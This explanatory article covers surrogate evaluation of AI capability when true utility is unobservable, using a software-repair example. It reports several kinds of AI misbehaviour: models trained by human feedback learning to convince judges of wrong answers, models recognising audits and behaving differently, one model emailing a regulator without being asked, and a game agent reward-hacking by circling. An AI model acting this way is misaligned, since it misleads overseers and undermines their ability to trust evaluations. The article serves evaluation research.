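# Surrogate evaluation: measuring AI capability when the true utility of its outputs cannot be observed

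## Golden utility, capability and the capability gap

Surrogate evaluation estimates how capable an AI system is from scores that stand in for the real worth of its work. Evaluators rely on it because they seldom know that worth when they have to judge the system. Tests, simulations, expert panels or a second AI model acting as judge can produce a score within hours or days, but the real worth of the work may not be known for years, and for some work it is never known.

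Surrogate evaluation matters most where AI systems match or outdo the people who check them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Superalignment is the extreme case of this problem. The survey *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024, last revised June 2026) defines it as "the process of supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence.

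An overlapping group of researchers supplied a formal vocabulary for the measurement side of the problem. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, a position paper, start from a function that scores how good an output really is. They call it golden utility. No evaluator has it, and they argue that observable scores can do enough of its work. Any such score is a surrogate. (Kim and colleagues keep the phrase "surrogate evaluation" for one kind of surrogate, tests in simplified cases. "Simplified-environment tests" is a clearer name for those.)

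### An example: repairing software faults

Suppose a firm that maintains a large software product wants to know whether an AI system fixes bugs better than its engineers do. The AI system and the engineers work through the same list of bugs and submit their fixes.

The firm would like to know the lifetime worth of each repair. This depends, for example, on whether the fault stays away, whether the repair breaks something else six months later, and whether it leaves the code so tangled that the next change takes twice as long. Lifetime worth serves as the golden utility here, and nobody at the firm can observe it on the day the repair arrives.

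The firm can see whether the repair passes the tests, which are small programs that run the software and check that it behaves as expected. Passing the tests is the surrogate. Tests take few resources to run and anyone can rerun them, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.

The firm also has a maintainer, who answers for a body of code and decides which changes go into it. The maintainer's review is the trusted judgement, meaning the most reliable assessment the firm can get. It is fallible and too costly to apply to every repair. Both limits appear in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which concerns people who describe software in ordinary language and leave an AI system to build it. According to the paper, reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise, and flaws in how the code is written easily distract a reviewer from whether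 the software does what its user asked for.

### Capability as an average of golden utility

Write U(x, y) for the golden utility of an output y on a task x. The capability of an AI system A is then the average of U over a set of tasks and over the outputs that A produces on them:

U(A) = E[U(x, y)], with y produced by A.

Human capability, U(H), is the same average when humans produce y. The capability gap is U(A) − U(H). Û denotes a surrogate, and its error on a given output is Û − U.

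The formula depends on three choices that are easy to overlook. One is the set of tasks. The AI system may score higher if the firm's list holds mostly shallow faults, while the engineers may score higher if most of the faults reach across the whole product. Capability is defined only over a list of tasks that someone has chosen.

The capability gap also depends on who H is. In a small experiment, Bowman and colleagues hired five people to answer specialised exam questions and another five to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words under a five-minute limit. In each group one person, working without the AI model's help, far outscored the other four, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the story. Both also beat the model's best result. The experimenters excluded them because the design needed people who lacked some knowledge or skill that the model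 could supply. That choice is reasonable for a study of supervision, but for a capability gap it determines whether the model is ahead. The model trails the best person in each group, while the experiment's premise was that it outperforms ordinary participants.

The remaining choice is the scale of U, which affects how good a surrogate has to be. *ARCANE* (2025), which describes a framework for steering AI systems towards what a stakeholder wants, gives two standards for a proxy û of the stakeholder's true utility U*. The stricter is the expected squared difference, E[(U* − û)²], which is zero only when the proxy equals the true utility almost everywhere. The looser is ordinal equivalence, which requires the proxy to rank all the outputs the system might produce in the same order as the true utility does. For example, a proxy that doubles every true score meets only the looser standard.

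Ordinal equivalence is enough for picking the best output on a task but not for measuring a capability gap, because a gap is a difference of averages. Suppose that every output of one party is worth 5, while the other party's outputs are worth 0 or 9 equally often. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first party is more capable. If the surrogate is the square of the true score, it ranks every output correctly, but the averages become 25 and 40.5, and the second party appears more capable.

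### One utility function or two

In a footnote, Kim and colleagues adopt a single global U for the work of both humans and AI. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives the human and the AI separate utility functions over the same actions, and treats misalignment as the difference between the two functions.

The choice changes what counts as a failure. With two functions, an AI system can do excellent work and still be misaligned, because its values can differ from its users' values and still lead to the same work for now. With one function, only the work counts, so an AI system whose repairs are as good as the engineers' gets the same score as they do, whatever produced the repairs. This simplification is sensible for measuring capability, because the firm wants to know about repairs, and a repair's lifetime worth doesn't depend on motive.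 Kim and colleagues also use it to define alignment, and as a definition it leaves out a good deal.

### Capacity, and a clash of terms

Capability is the golden utility that a system's outputs achieve. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from capacity (C), the knowledge and skill that a system has whether or not its outputs show it. The two can differ greatly. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice, an example they take from Ajeya Cotra. A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed talk from social media, so its answers may not reflect the best of what it knows.

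Kim and colleagues cite Bowman and colleagues for this distinction, but the two papers use the words differently. Bowman and colleagues call a system "capable" of a task if a small or moderate intervention can make it perform well, such as a few good examples in the prompt or further training on a moderate amount of good data. The idea is that such an intervention could not have created the skill, so most of it must already have been there. Kim and colleagues call this capacity. If the system has the skill in this sense but does poorly when simply asked to do the task, Bowman and colleagues call it "misaligned". Kim and colleagues would say that its capability falls short of its capacity.

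An advantage of the definition by light intervention is that the firm can apply it in practice, by giving its AI system a few examples of good repairs and seeing how much it improves. However, failing to draw out a skill does not prove that the skill is absent, so the result is at best a lower bound on capacity. The firm would also judge the improvement by the tests, so its estimate of capacity would depend on a surrogate too, which makes capacity no easier to observe than golden utility, and arguably harder.

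### From matching humans to exceeding them

With these quantities Kim and colleagues define alignment (their Definition 2.1) as a small value of

|U(A) − U(H)|.

An aligned system does about as well as humans by the golden measure. This is a natural target while AI systems are weaker than people, since closing the gap means raising the system to the human level. One objection is that the target only compares averages. An AI system that is excellent on half the faults and hopeless on the rest could match a team of engineers who are middling on all of them.

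The definition also fails when the AI is meant to exceed humans. Suppose human capability is 60 on some scale. A system at 35 and a system at 85 are both 25 points away, so Definition 2.1 treats them as equally aligned, and the quickest way to align the better system would be to make it worse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat human capability as a lower bound instead of a target.

A lower bound leaves open how far above it the system should be, and this is where capacity comes in. Kim and colleagues define superalignment (Definition 2.2) as minimising

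|D_U − D_C|,

where D_U compares the AI's capability with that of humans and D_C compares their capacities. The quantity between the bars is the capability–capacity gap. If a system's lead over humans in knowledge and skill is large while its lead in actual work is small, it holds a great deal that its outputs do not show, and by this definition superalignment has some way to go.

How the comparisons work is left open: Kim and colleagues call D_U and D_C only "comparable measures". The most obvious reading is plain subtraction, with D_U = U(A) − U(H) and D_C = C(A) − C(H). Rearranging then gives

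D_U − D_C = [C(H) − U(H)] − [C(A) − U(A)].

The first bracket is the amount by which humans fall short of their own capacity, and the second is the same shortfall for the AI. The difference is zero when the two shortfalls are equal. Suppose humans have a capacity of 70 and a capability of 60, and the AI has a capacity of 95. The AI then meets the definition exactly when its capability is 85. At 75 it misses by 10 points, as it should. But it also misses by 10 at 95, where it uses its full capacity. The definition therefore penalizes the AI for wasting less of its skill than people waste of theirs, which is a milder form of the fault that Kim and colleagues removed from Definition 2.1.

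Another measure, such as a ratio instead of a difference, might avoid this. But any measure would still have to put capability and capacity on a common scale, and it is far from clear what that scale would be. The firm can perhaps imagine the lifetime worth of a repair in money, but hardly the worth of knowing how to make one. This vagueness matters because, until somebody specifies D_U, there is no fact about whether a given surrogate approximates it well. The simplest specification is a difference of average golden utilities, which is what the term "capability gap" means.

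### Three things that "the true utility of a human" can mean

Kim and colleagues write that access to the true utility of humans is infeasible. They are not referring to the privacy of people's wishes or feelings, though readers can easily think so, partly because of the notation.

**U(H)** is the golden score of human work, where H is the human who does the task. In the firm, U(H) is the average lifetime worth of the engineers' repairs. The sentence about infeasible access refers to this quantity. The engineers' repairs are no easier to score than the AI system's, so neither side of the capability gap can be observed.

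**Û_H** is a human's judgement of an output, whoever or whatever produced it. The maintainer's verdict on a repair by the AI system is a value of Û_H. This verdict is perfectly observable, since the maintainer only has to write it down. The hat marks it as a surrogate, with errors of its own.

Utility can mean **what benefits or satisfies a person**, as it does in everyday speech and in economics. An engineer may enjoy or dread writing repairs, and a customer may be glad that the fault is gone.

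These can differ completely. An excellent repair may get a poor mark from a hurried reviewer and make the engineer miss a weekend with the family. Knowing more about people would therefore not supply the missing information. Even if all the firm's engineers honestly reported how satisfied they were, the firm would still not know how long their repairs will last.

Utility is also hard to specify when it depends on people's wishes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that a reward function (the score that a system learns to increase) is hard to write down partly because the user understands the task's objective only implicitly. The U* in *ARCANE* raises a similar difficulty, since it is a stakeholder's utility that others can only partly observe. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of what researchers try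 to align large models with, sorts the goals into human instructions, human preferences and human values. For the firm, these goals could easily favour different repairs: the one that follows the fault report to the letter, the one the manager likes best, and the one that treats the product's users most fairly. A single golden U presupposes that someone has already decided how much each goal counts. Kim and colleagues assume that such a function exists, which is a fair starting point for a theory of measurement, but anyone who applies the theory has to decide what "good" means before estimating it.

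### The argument that surrogates suffice

Kim and colleagues do not conclude from the absence of golden utility that superalignment is hopeless. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Golden utility is unavailable. No evaluator can obtain the true scores of human work or of AI work.
2. Surrogates can nevertheless approximate D_U, the comparison between the AI's capability and that of humans. Kim and colleagues describe three families of evaluation for the purpose.
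3. Moderate gaps can therefore be closed without golden signals, if good supervision can be constructed.

To approximate D_U, as step 2 requires, a surrogate need not be right about any single repair, or even about the average. If the tests overrate every repair by the same amount, the error cancels when the firm subtracts one average from the other, and the measured gap is exact. If the tests overrate the AI system's repairs more than the engineers', the difference, called differential error, carries over into the measured gap. Step 2 therefore depends on how surrogates err across two quite different kinds of worker, which nobody can establish from the definitions alone. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues call a complete evaluation framework an open challenge.

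Step 3 follows less directly from step 2 than the word "therefore" implies. In step 2, the AI system does its work and someone estimates how good the work is. In step 3, someone uses a signal to change the system, and the changed system produces different work, on which the old surrogate may err in new ways. The firm's tests might give a fair comparison today but a badly misleading one after a year of training the AI system to pass them.

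Most of the argument depends on the condition at the end. Supervision here means the labels or feedback that a system learns from. Once an AI system is more capable than the people or models that provide this supervision, those people or models are weak supervisors, and their supervision must be good enough to improve work that they could not have done themselves. For the firm, the maintainer's reviews would have to keep improving the AI system's repairs even after those repairs had become better than the maintainer's own.

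## Why golden utility cannot be observed directly

Every surrogate adds error, so an evaluator should first decide whether one is needed. Kim and colleagues argue that it is, because people can neither solve nor verify tasks far beyond human ability. But utility can also be unobservable for ordinary tasks. The software firm, for example, cannot observe the lifetime worth of a routine bug fix. Enough time and money would overcome some of the obstacles to observing it, but not all of them.

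### Consequences arrive late

The firm can wait and see whether a fault comes back. Reviewing repairs from five years ago to see how each one fared would be expensive but possible. The answer, however, arrives long after the decision it was meant to inform, and by then the firm has probably replaced the AI system that wrote the repair.

Early signs of a tool's value can differ from later ones. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than developers without them, but did not release proportionally more new software. Counting code would have overstated how much the tools helped the people who use the software.

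Waiting also cannot fully reveal a repair's worth, because that depends partly on what would have happened without the repair, which nobody ever sees. The research organisation Epoch AI faced this problem when estimating how much effort AI saved software engineers. It had no engineers doing the same work without AI, so it relied on noisy estimates by language models. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

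The firm cannot observe the missing comparison for a single piece of work, but it can estimate the average difference that the choice of worker makes. To do this, it assigns bugs at random to the AI system or to its engineers and compares the average results of the two groups. This estimate is enough to measure the capability gap, although the firm still has to wait for the results.

### Expert assessment is costly

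Instead of waiting, the firm could ask the maintainer for a verdict now, but the maintainer's time is limited, and AI tools can make it scarcer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents (AI systems that carry out longer tasks on their own), reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Code review became a bottleneck, which kept some of the gains in coding from producing more software.

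Cost alone does not prevent the firm from measuring capability, because it can estimate the average score from a random sample of repairs. If the maintainer's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average from a sample of n repairs has a standard error of 20/√n, which is one point for 400 repairs. The number of unreviewed repairs hardly affects this error. If the maintainer also scores 400 of the engineers' repairs, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points.

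The firm gets a precise estimate of the maintainer's average verdict. If the maintainer consistently overrates tidy code, the estimate includes that error, and more reviews by the same person won't remove it.

### People misjudge how much AI helps them

A much easier way to find out what an AI tool is worth is to ask its users. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared users' beliefs with a measurement of how much AI tools contributed. Their randomised trial studied people working with AI tools, so it did not measure what an AI system can do alone, but it did test whether people can tell how much such a system contributes.

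The participants, 16 experienced open-source developers, completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, developers were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI tools. When they had access, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the then-current models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI actually took 19% longer.

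The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement is better established, because even at the lower end of the interval, the true effect would be 22 percentage points away from what they believed afterwards.

One limit of the design is that the developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large open-ended work, where AI might have helped more.

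This problem grew in the follow-up trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its results an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. In METR's (2026) figures, the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

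METR believes the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to this selection effect. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

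Both trials measured time rather than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the two separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value when AI changes what people work on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the display matters little to the project.

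The answers about value are not much more trustworthy than the answers about speed. Two questions should have produced equivalent answers, but did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is also far from representative.

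Because people misjudge how much AI helps them, the firm can't rely on asking them and needs more expensive trials that compare work done with and without AI. It can check their estimates of time with a clock, but it has no equally simple way to check their estimates of value. The second trial suggests that such trials are also getting harder to run, because fewer people agree to work without AI.

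### Judges may be weaker than the system

The maintainer may also be unable to tell a good repair from a bad one, particularly when the AI system knows more about the code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports an early experiment on this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on questions about stories and 18% on programming problems. The models are long out of date, but a method that rewards approval can still produce answers that win approval without being right.

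One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-4-Turbo and the stronger GPT-4o. Over three rounds, one model defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long stories that the judge could not see, and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Guessing between the two answers gives 50% accuracy. The accuracies below come from the appendix, which reports the two datasets separately, while the main text averages them. In both debate columns, GPT-4-Turbo argued the other side.

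| Questions | Judge | No debate | GPT-4o defends the right answer | GPT-4o defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | GPT-4-Turbo | 48.1% | 79.5% | 68.6% |
| QuALITY | GPT-4o | 46.8% | 83.0% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | GPT-4-Turbo | 52.7% | 55.4% | 52.0% |
| GPQA | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.8% | 51.9% |

On QuALITY, debate helped a judge who would otherwise have been guessing, even when the stronger model defended the wrong answer. On GPQA, debate helped little and could lower the judge's accuracy. The GPT-4o judge scored 65.0% alone, 59.9% when GPT-4o argued both sides, and 51.9% when GPT-4o defended the wrong answer.

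The experiment is too small to support much more than this. Kim and colleagues report using 47 questions and averaging four runs of each set-up. The counts in their appendix fit that number for QuALITY (94 judgements per set-up) but not for GPQA (300). With 47 questions, each question is worth about two percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater, but on QuALITY the stronger judge did worse than the weaker one when GPT-4o defended the wrong answer. That gap is fewer than three questions, which is too small to count for or against their conclusion.

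The judges were also AI models. Kim and colleagues present the results as evidence that humans might be misled, which is plausible, but they did not test any humans. Their instructions for GPQA asked the judge to decide who argued most convincingly, which is slightly different from deciding which answer is right.

Whether a weak judge makes observation impossible depends on why the judge is weak. On QuALITY, the judges lacked only the story, and when they had access to it, without any debate, they scored 93.9% and 97.9%. Similarly, a maintainer who lacks time or knowledge can take longer or call in a specialist, which costs money. If nobody could assess a repair even with unlimited time, the firm has no better judge to hire. It may still learn something from the consequences, because it can see whether the fault returns even if it doesn't understand the repair.

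### People disagree about what counts as good

Two maintainers with the same information may still disagree because they value different things. Suppose the AI system's repairs average 80 points for reliability and 40 for readability, while the engineers' repairs average 55 and 60. A maintainer who weights the two equally ranks the AI system higher, by 60 to 57.5. Another, who gives readability 60% of the weight, ranks the engineers higher, by 58 to 56. Neither has made a mistake, and watching the software for another ten years would not show which weighting is correct.

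Disagreement of this kind is common when people rate the work of AI systems. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that raters may reasonably differ on whether a long answer is helpful, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. They distinguish such differences from inattention, and from cases where a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but must pick one. Evaluators usually merge an item's ratings into one label they treat as correct. In an experiment on toxicity, the model judge selected this way performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues chose by allowing for several correct ratings.

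A pluralist about values would therefore object to the single golden utility function, U, that Kim and colleagues assume. If informed people can disagree without being wrong, there may be no single function for a surrogate to approximate. Kim and colleagues reply in footnotes that U is deliberately coarse and covers only what is universally beneficial, and that their framework does not depend on any particular kind of value. Depending on the supervision, U could express universal values, such as fairness, or the values of a particular culture.

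The reply about coarseness is partly right. Almost everyone prefers software that does not lose their data. If one party's repairs were both more reliable and more readable, every positive weighting of the two qualities would put that party ahead. A coarse U can therefore settle clear cases, but it is much less useful when the parties are close or when each is better at something different.

The reply about culture, however, means there is no longer a single U. If each culture has its own utility function, each also has its own capability gap, and an AI system may be ahead under one function and behind under another. Letting the supervision determine U is also a problem, because U was supposed to be the standard for judging the supervision.

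Part of the disagreement among raters is error, which clearer instructions and more careful raters can reduce at a cost. The rest comes from differences in values, and spending more can't remove it because there is no further fact to observe. The firm has to either choose how to weight those values and state the weights, or report a separate gap for each group whose values differ.

### Choices do not identify a utility function

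Another approach is to infer what people value from their choices. Economists call the result revealed preference. This avoids people's unreliable answers about themselves, but choices also leave much about their values uncertain.

Start with a perfectly rational person, who always picks the option with the highest expected utility, even among gambles. Replace this person's utility function U with V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The person would make exactly the same choices. The choices therefore fix the utility function only up to its scale (a) and its origin (b), much as the same temperature can be stated in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For the capability gap this gives

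V(A) − V(H) = a[U(A) − U(H)].

Subtracting one utility from another cancels the origin, and changing the unit doesn't change the sign of the difference. A rational person's choices would therefore show who is ahead and whether the lead had doubled since last year, but the size of the lead would have no meaning until somebody fixed a unit.

Real people are not perfectly rational, and this makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

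p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. Their proof uses the planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Suppose the maintainer always accepts the shorter of two repairs. This behaviour fits at least three explanations:

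- The maintainer wants short repairs and chooses well. A short repair is worth 1, a long one 0, and the maintainer picks the higher.
- The maintainer wants long repairs and chooses as badly as possible. A short repair is worth −1, a long one 0, and the maintainer picks the lower.
- The maintainer doesn't care. Both are worth 0, and picking the shorter is pure habit.

These explanations all fit every choice that the maintainer will ever make, so observing more choices cannot show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, and such an observer could still end up working towards the opposite of what the maintainer wants.

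Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot rule out the second explanation, absurd as it seems, by preferring the simplest one. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Artificial explanations like those on the list are among the simplest by this measure, since each takes the behaviour as given and adds very little to it. Reversing both what a person wants and how the person chooses also takes very little extra code, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

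The true explanation is probably longer than the artificial ones, because it has to specify a real person's many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments for this last step and state it as a conjecture. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, somebody could design a language that makes it short.

They do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree in their judgements of what others want and where they go wrong. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and an evaluator can adopt some of these. For example, assuming that nobody consistently picks what they like least rules out the second explanation. Assuming that people choose better with more time makes further observations useful. If the maintainer accepts short repairs late in the day but prefers long ones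 after reviewing them on a quiet morning, the late choices are more likely due to haste than to a preference for short repairs.

Such assumptions restore some information, but they can be wrong. A common one is that people's mistakes are random noise, when many are systematic. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes is not always reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements of rationality differed between cultures, and others in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

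An evaluator thus cannot infer utility from choices alone, but can partly infer it by making assumptions about people. How much this matters depends on how the evaluator defines good work. If the firm defines the worth of a repair by the crashes it prevents and the later work it saves, the firm can count both without knowing what the maintainer wants. If the firm defines good work as work that satisfies its users, it needs to know what they want, and it can't infer that from their choices without such assumptions.

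### Where direct scoring works

An evaluator needs no surrogate when a rule completely determines the score and someone can apply it at once. In chess, for example, the final position shows who has won. A computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, even if it could not have found the proof itself.

This weakens Kim and colleagues' example of work beyond human judgement, an AI system's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is an unsolved conjecture in mathematics. They argue that even experts might be unable to assess such a proof. That could well be true of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. But if the AI system also supplied a formal version, mathematicians who could not follow the argument could check it by computer.

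Formal checking verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind. The check also doesn't measure whether the proof explains why the theorem is true or provides methods for other problems, which mathematicians may value more than the result itself.

Game scores have a similar limit. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that earned it a high score for crashing round in circles. The game counted the points correctly, but they were still a surrogate for how well the system could race.

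## Choosing a surrogate

When no rule can score the work directly, an evaluator must choose a surrogate and assume how its scores relate to golden utility. Kim and colleagues describe three options: tests in simplified environments, extrapolation along a series of models and tasks, and peer review. Evaluators also use tasks with checkable answers, AI models as judges, simulated users, and a newer method that scores an answer by how well it predicts other answers. They combine these methods. For example, a simulated environment often includes a simulated user, and a model judge may assign the final score.

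### Simplified environments

The software firm could let the AI system work on a copy of its product, where a bad repair harms nobody. In the formal version that Kim and colleagues give, the evaluator runs system A on simplified inputs in a controlled environment and looks for hazardous cases x̂. For each case, the evaluator compares what the system did, A(x̂), with the safe behaviour ŷ that it should have shown:

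Û = Û(A(x̂), ŷ).

Their example is a self-driving system in a virtual world with varied traffic, weather and pedestrians.

The formula requires somebody to know the safe behaviour ŷ already. That is easy if the hazard is deleting the customer database, but hard if the system's work goes beyond what the evaluator can judge. In that case, the environment only lets the evaluator observe the system safely, and the score has to come from another surrogate. The evaluator must also assume that the system would behave the same way outside the environment.

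One early example, which Kim and colleagues cite, is ToolEmu (2024) by Ruan and colleagues. It tests agents that use software tools, with a language model simulating the tools. When the agent issues a command, the model generates output that the real tool might have returned. Evaluators can therefore test agents in many dangerous situations without building each tool or risking a real account.

A model that imitates tools may write a reply that no real tool would give, causing the agent to fail for a reason that could never occur in practice. To check for this, evaluators can have people judge which of the simulated failures could have happened with real tools. Suppose an agent fails in 30 of 100 simulated runs, and people find 20 of those failures realistic and the other 10 false alarms. The agent's real failure rate could still be above 20%, because the check misses failures that the simulation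 never produced. For example, if the imitated tools always replied promptly and in full, the simulation would not show failures caused by slow or incomplete replies.

Newer environments control the tools more tightly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) gives each scenario a list of tool roles, such as observing, acting safely, crossing a boundary, and taking a high-impact step afterwards. The simulated tools update a record of the scenario's state and base their replies on it, without contacting any real service.

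*MCP-Persona* (2026) directly compares simulated tools with real ones, using 14 tools from the office application Lark and 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The real and simulated tools started from the same state. Simulations based only on the tools' documentation produced generic error messages. Simulations that also drew on the real tools' observed behaviour reproduced specific error codes and formats, and scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. This evidence is useful because part of an agent's skill is recovering from errors, but similar replies don't guarantee that an agent will perform as well with the simulated tools as with the real ones.

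*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) criticises simulated tools for leaving out many of the difficulties of real ones, and instead uses real tools from 32 applications. For ordinary bug fixes, the firm can do the same at little risk by giving the AI system a working copy of the product. Simulated tools are more useful when failures would be dangerous or too rare to wait for.

### Simulated users

Some work depends on a conversation with the person who wants it done. A simulated user is a language model that plays this person. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes training agents with one model that simulates both the tools and the user. The model writes the results of the agent's tool calls, and it also answers the agent's messages as the user, following a prompt that contains the user's intent, a persona and a list of the agent's tools.

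The paper defends simulated tools with the example of a weather search. It argues that it matters little whether the simulated reply gives Seattle's actual weather, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. This is convincing for tools, but less so for users. A user's messages partly determine what counts as good work, so an evaluator has to assume that the simulated user asks, answers and changes course much as real users do.

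The prompt gives this simulated user a definite intent and knowledge of the agent's tools, whereas a customer who reports a fault may not know what caused it or what repair would help. An agent that is bad at clarifying vague requests could therefore score well. Simulated users are most useful when the evaluator can check the outcome independently, for example by confirming that the agent changed the right booking. If the simulated user also rates its own satisfaction, that rating is only a model judge's score.

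### When the system recognises the test

The main objection to simulated environments is that an AI system may recognise the simulation and behave differently. This matters particularly for conduct, which Kim and colleagues include in golden utility alongside skill. Good behaviour in an obvious simulation is very weak evidence that the firm's AI system wouldn't disable an inconvenient test when nobody is watching.

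In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, to measure the problem. Like ToolEmu, Petri uses a language model to imitate the tools. This model, called the auditor, also writes the scenario from a short instruction and exchanges messages with the model under test, called the target. A judge model then scores the transcript.

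One sign of recognition is the target writing that it might be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models did so in 17% to 21% of audits. This is a lower bound on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They therefore also used a "realism win rate", for which a copy of the target reads a transcript from an audit and a transcript from real use, then picks the more realistic one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit 50% of the time. This measure is likely to overstate recognition, because comparing two transcripts on request is probably easier than noticing a test unprompted.

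To make audits more realistic, the auditor drafted four versions of each action. A copy of the target criticised each version, the auditor revised it, and after two such rounds the copy chose the version that looked most like real use.

| Target | Realism win rate, standard audit | With revised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
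| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

They also ran coding audits inside the software that programmers use with each model, such as Claude Code. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5, while the improvements for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the highest rate for every target. But when audits began with the first message of a real coding session, so that the task itself would not reveal the audit, the rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with either method alone.

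So models can still tell most of these audits from real use. That doesn't mean they behave differently in them, and Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game evaluations. The more realistic audits did elicit different behaviour. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, but in the realistic ones it raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm the auditor had placed inside routine work.

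Recognition is not the only possible explanation, because the scenarios had also changed. The realistic audits were subtler and longer, and they no longer contained the situations that had triggered the behavior in GPT-5.5. They also followed their instructions less closely, with the score for this falling from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. Making a test more realistic may therefore change what it measures.

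Another approach starts from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model continues real conversations with identifying details removed. The model then showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as it did in ordinary traffic. The firm could similarly replay last year's bug reports on last year's code. A replay is fully real only until the new system first departs from the record. After that, somebody has to simulate the responses again.

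### Extrapolation

Extrapolation starts from cases that an evaluator can score. Kim and colleagues take models A₁, …, A_K of increasing capacity and tasks x₁, …, x_K of increasing difficulty, and score the output yᵢ of each model on the matching task. They then look at whether the scores

Û(y₁), Û(y₂), …, Û(y_K)

rise steadily or follow a U shape, which might reveal a misalignment that appears only at a certain scale. An evaluator can also extend the trend to a model or task beyond the range that anyone can score.

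Because the model and the task change together, a fall in the scores could mean either that the newest model is less reliable or that its task is harder. Running every model on every task would separate these two explanations, but a series of three models would then need nine scores instead of three.

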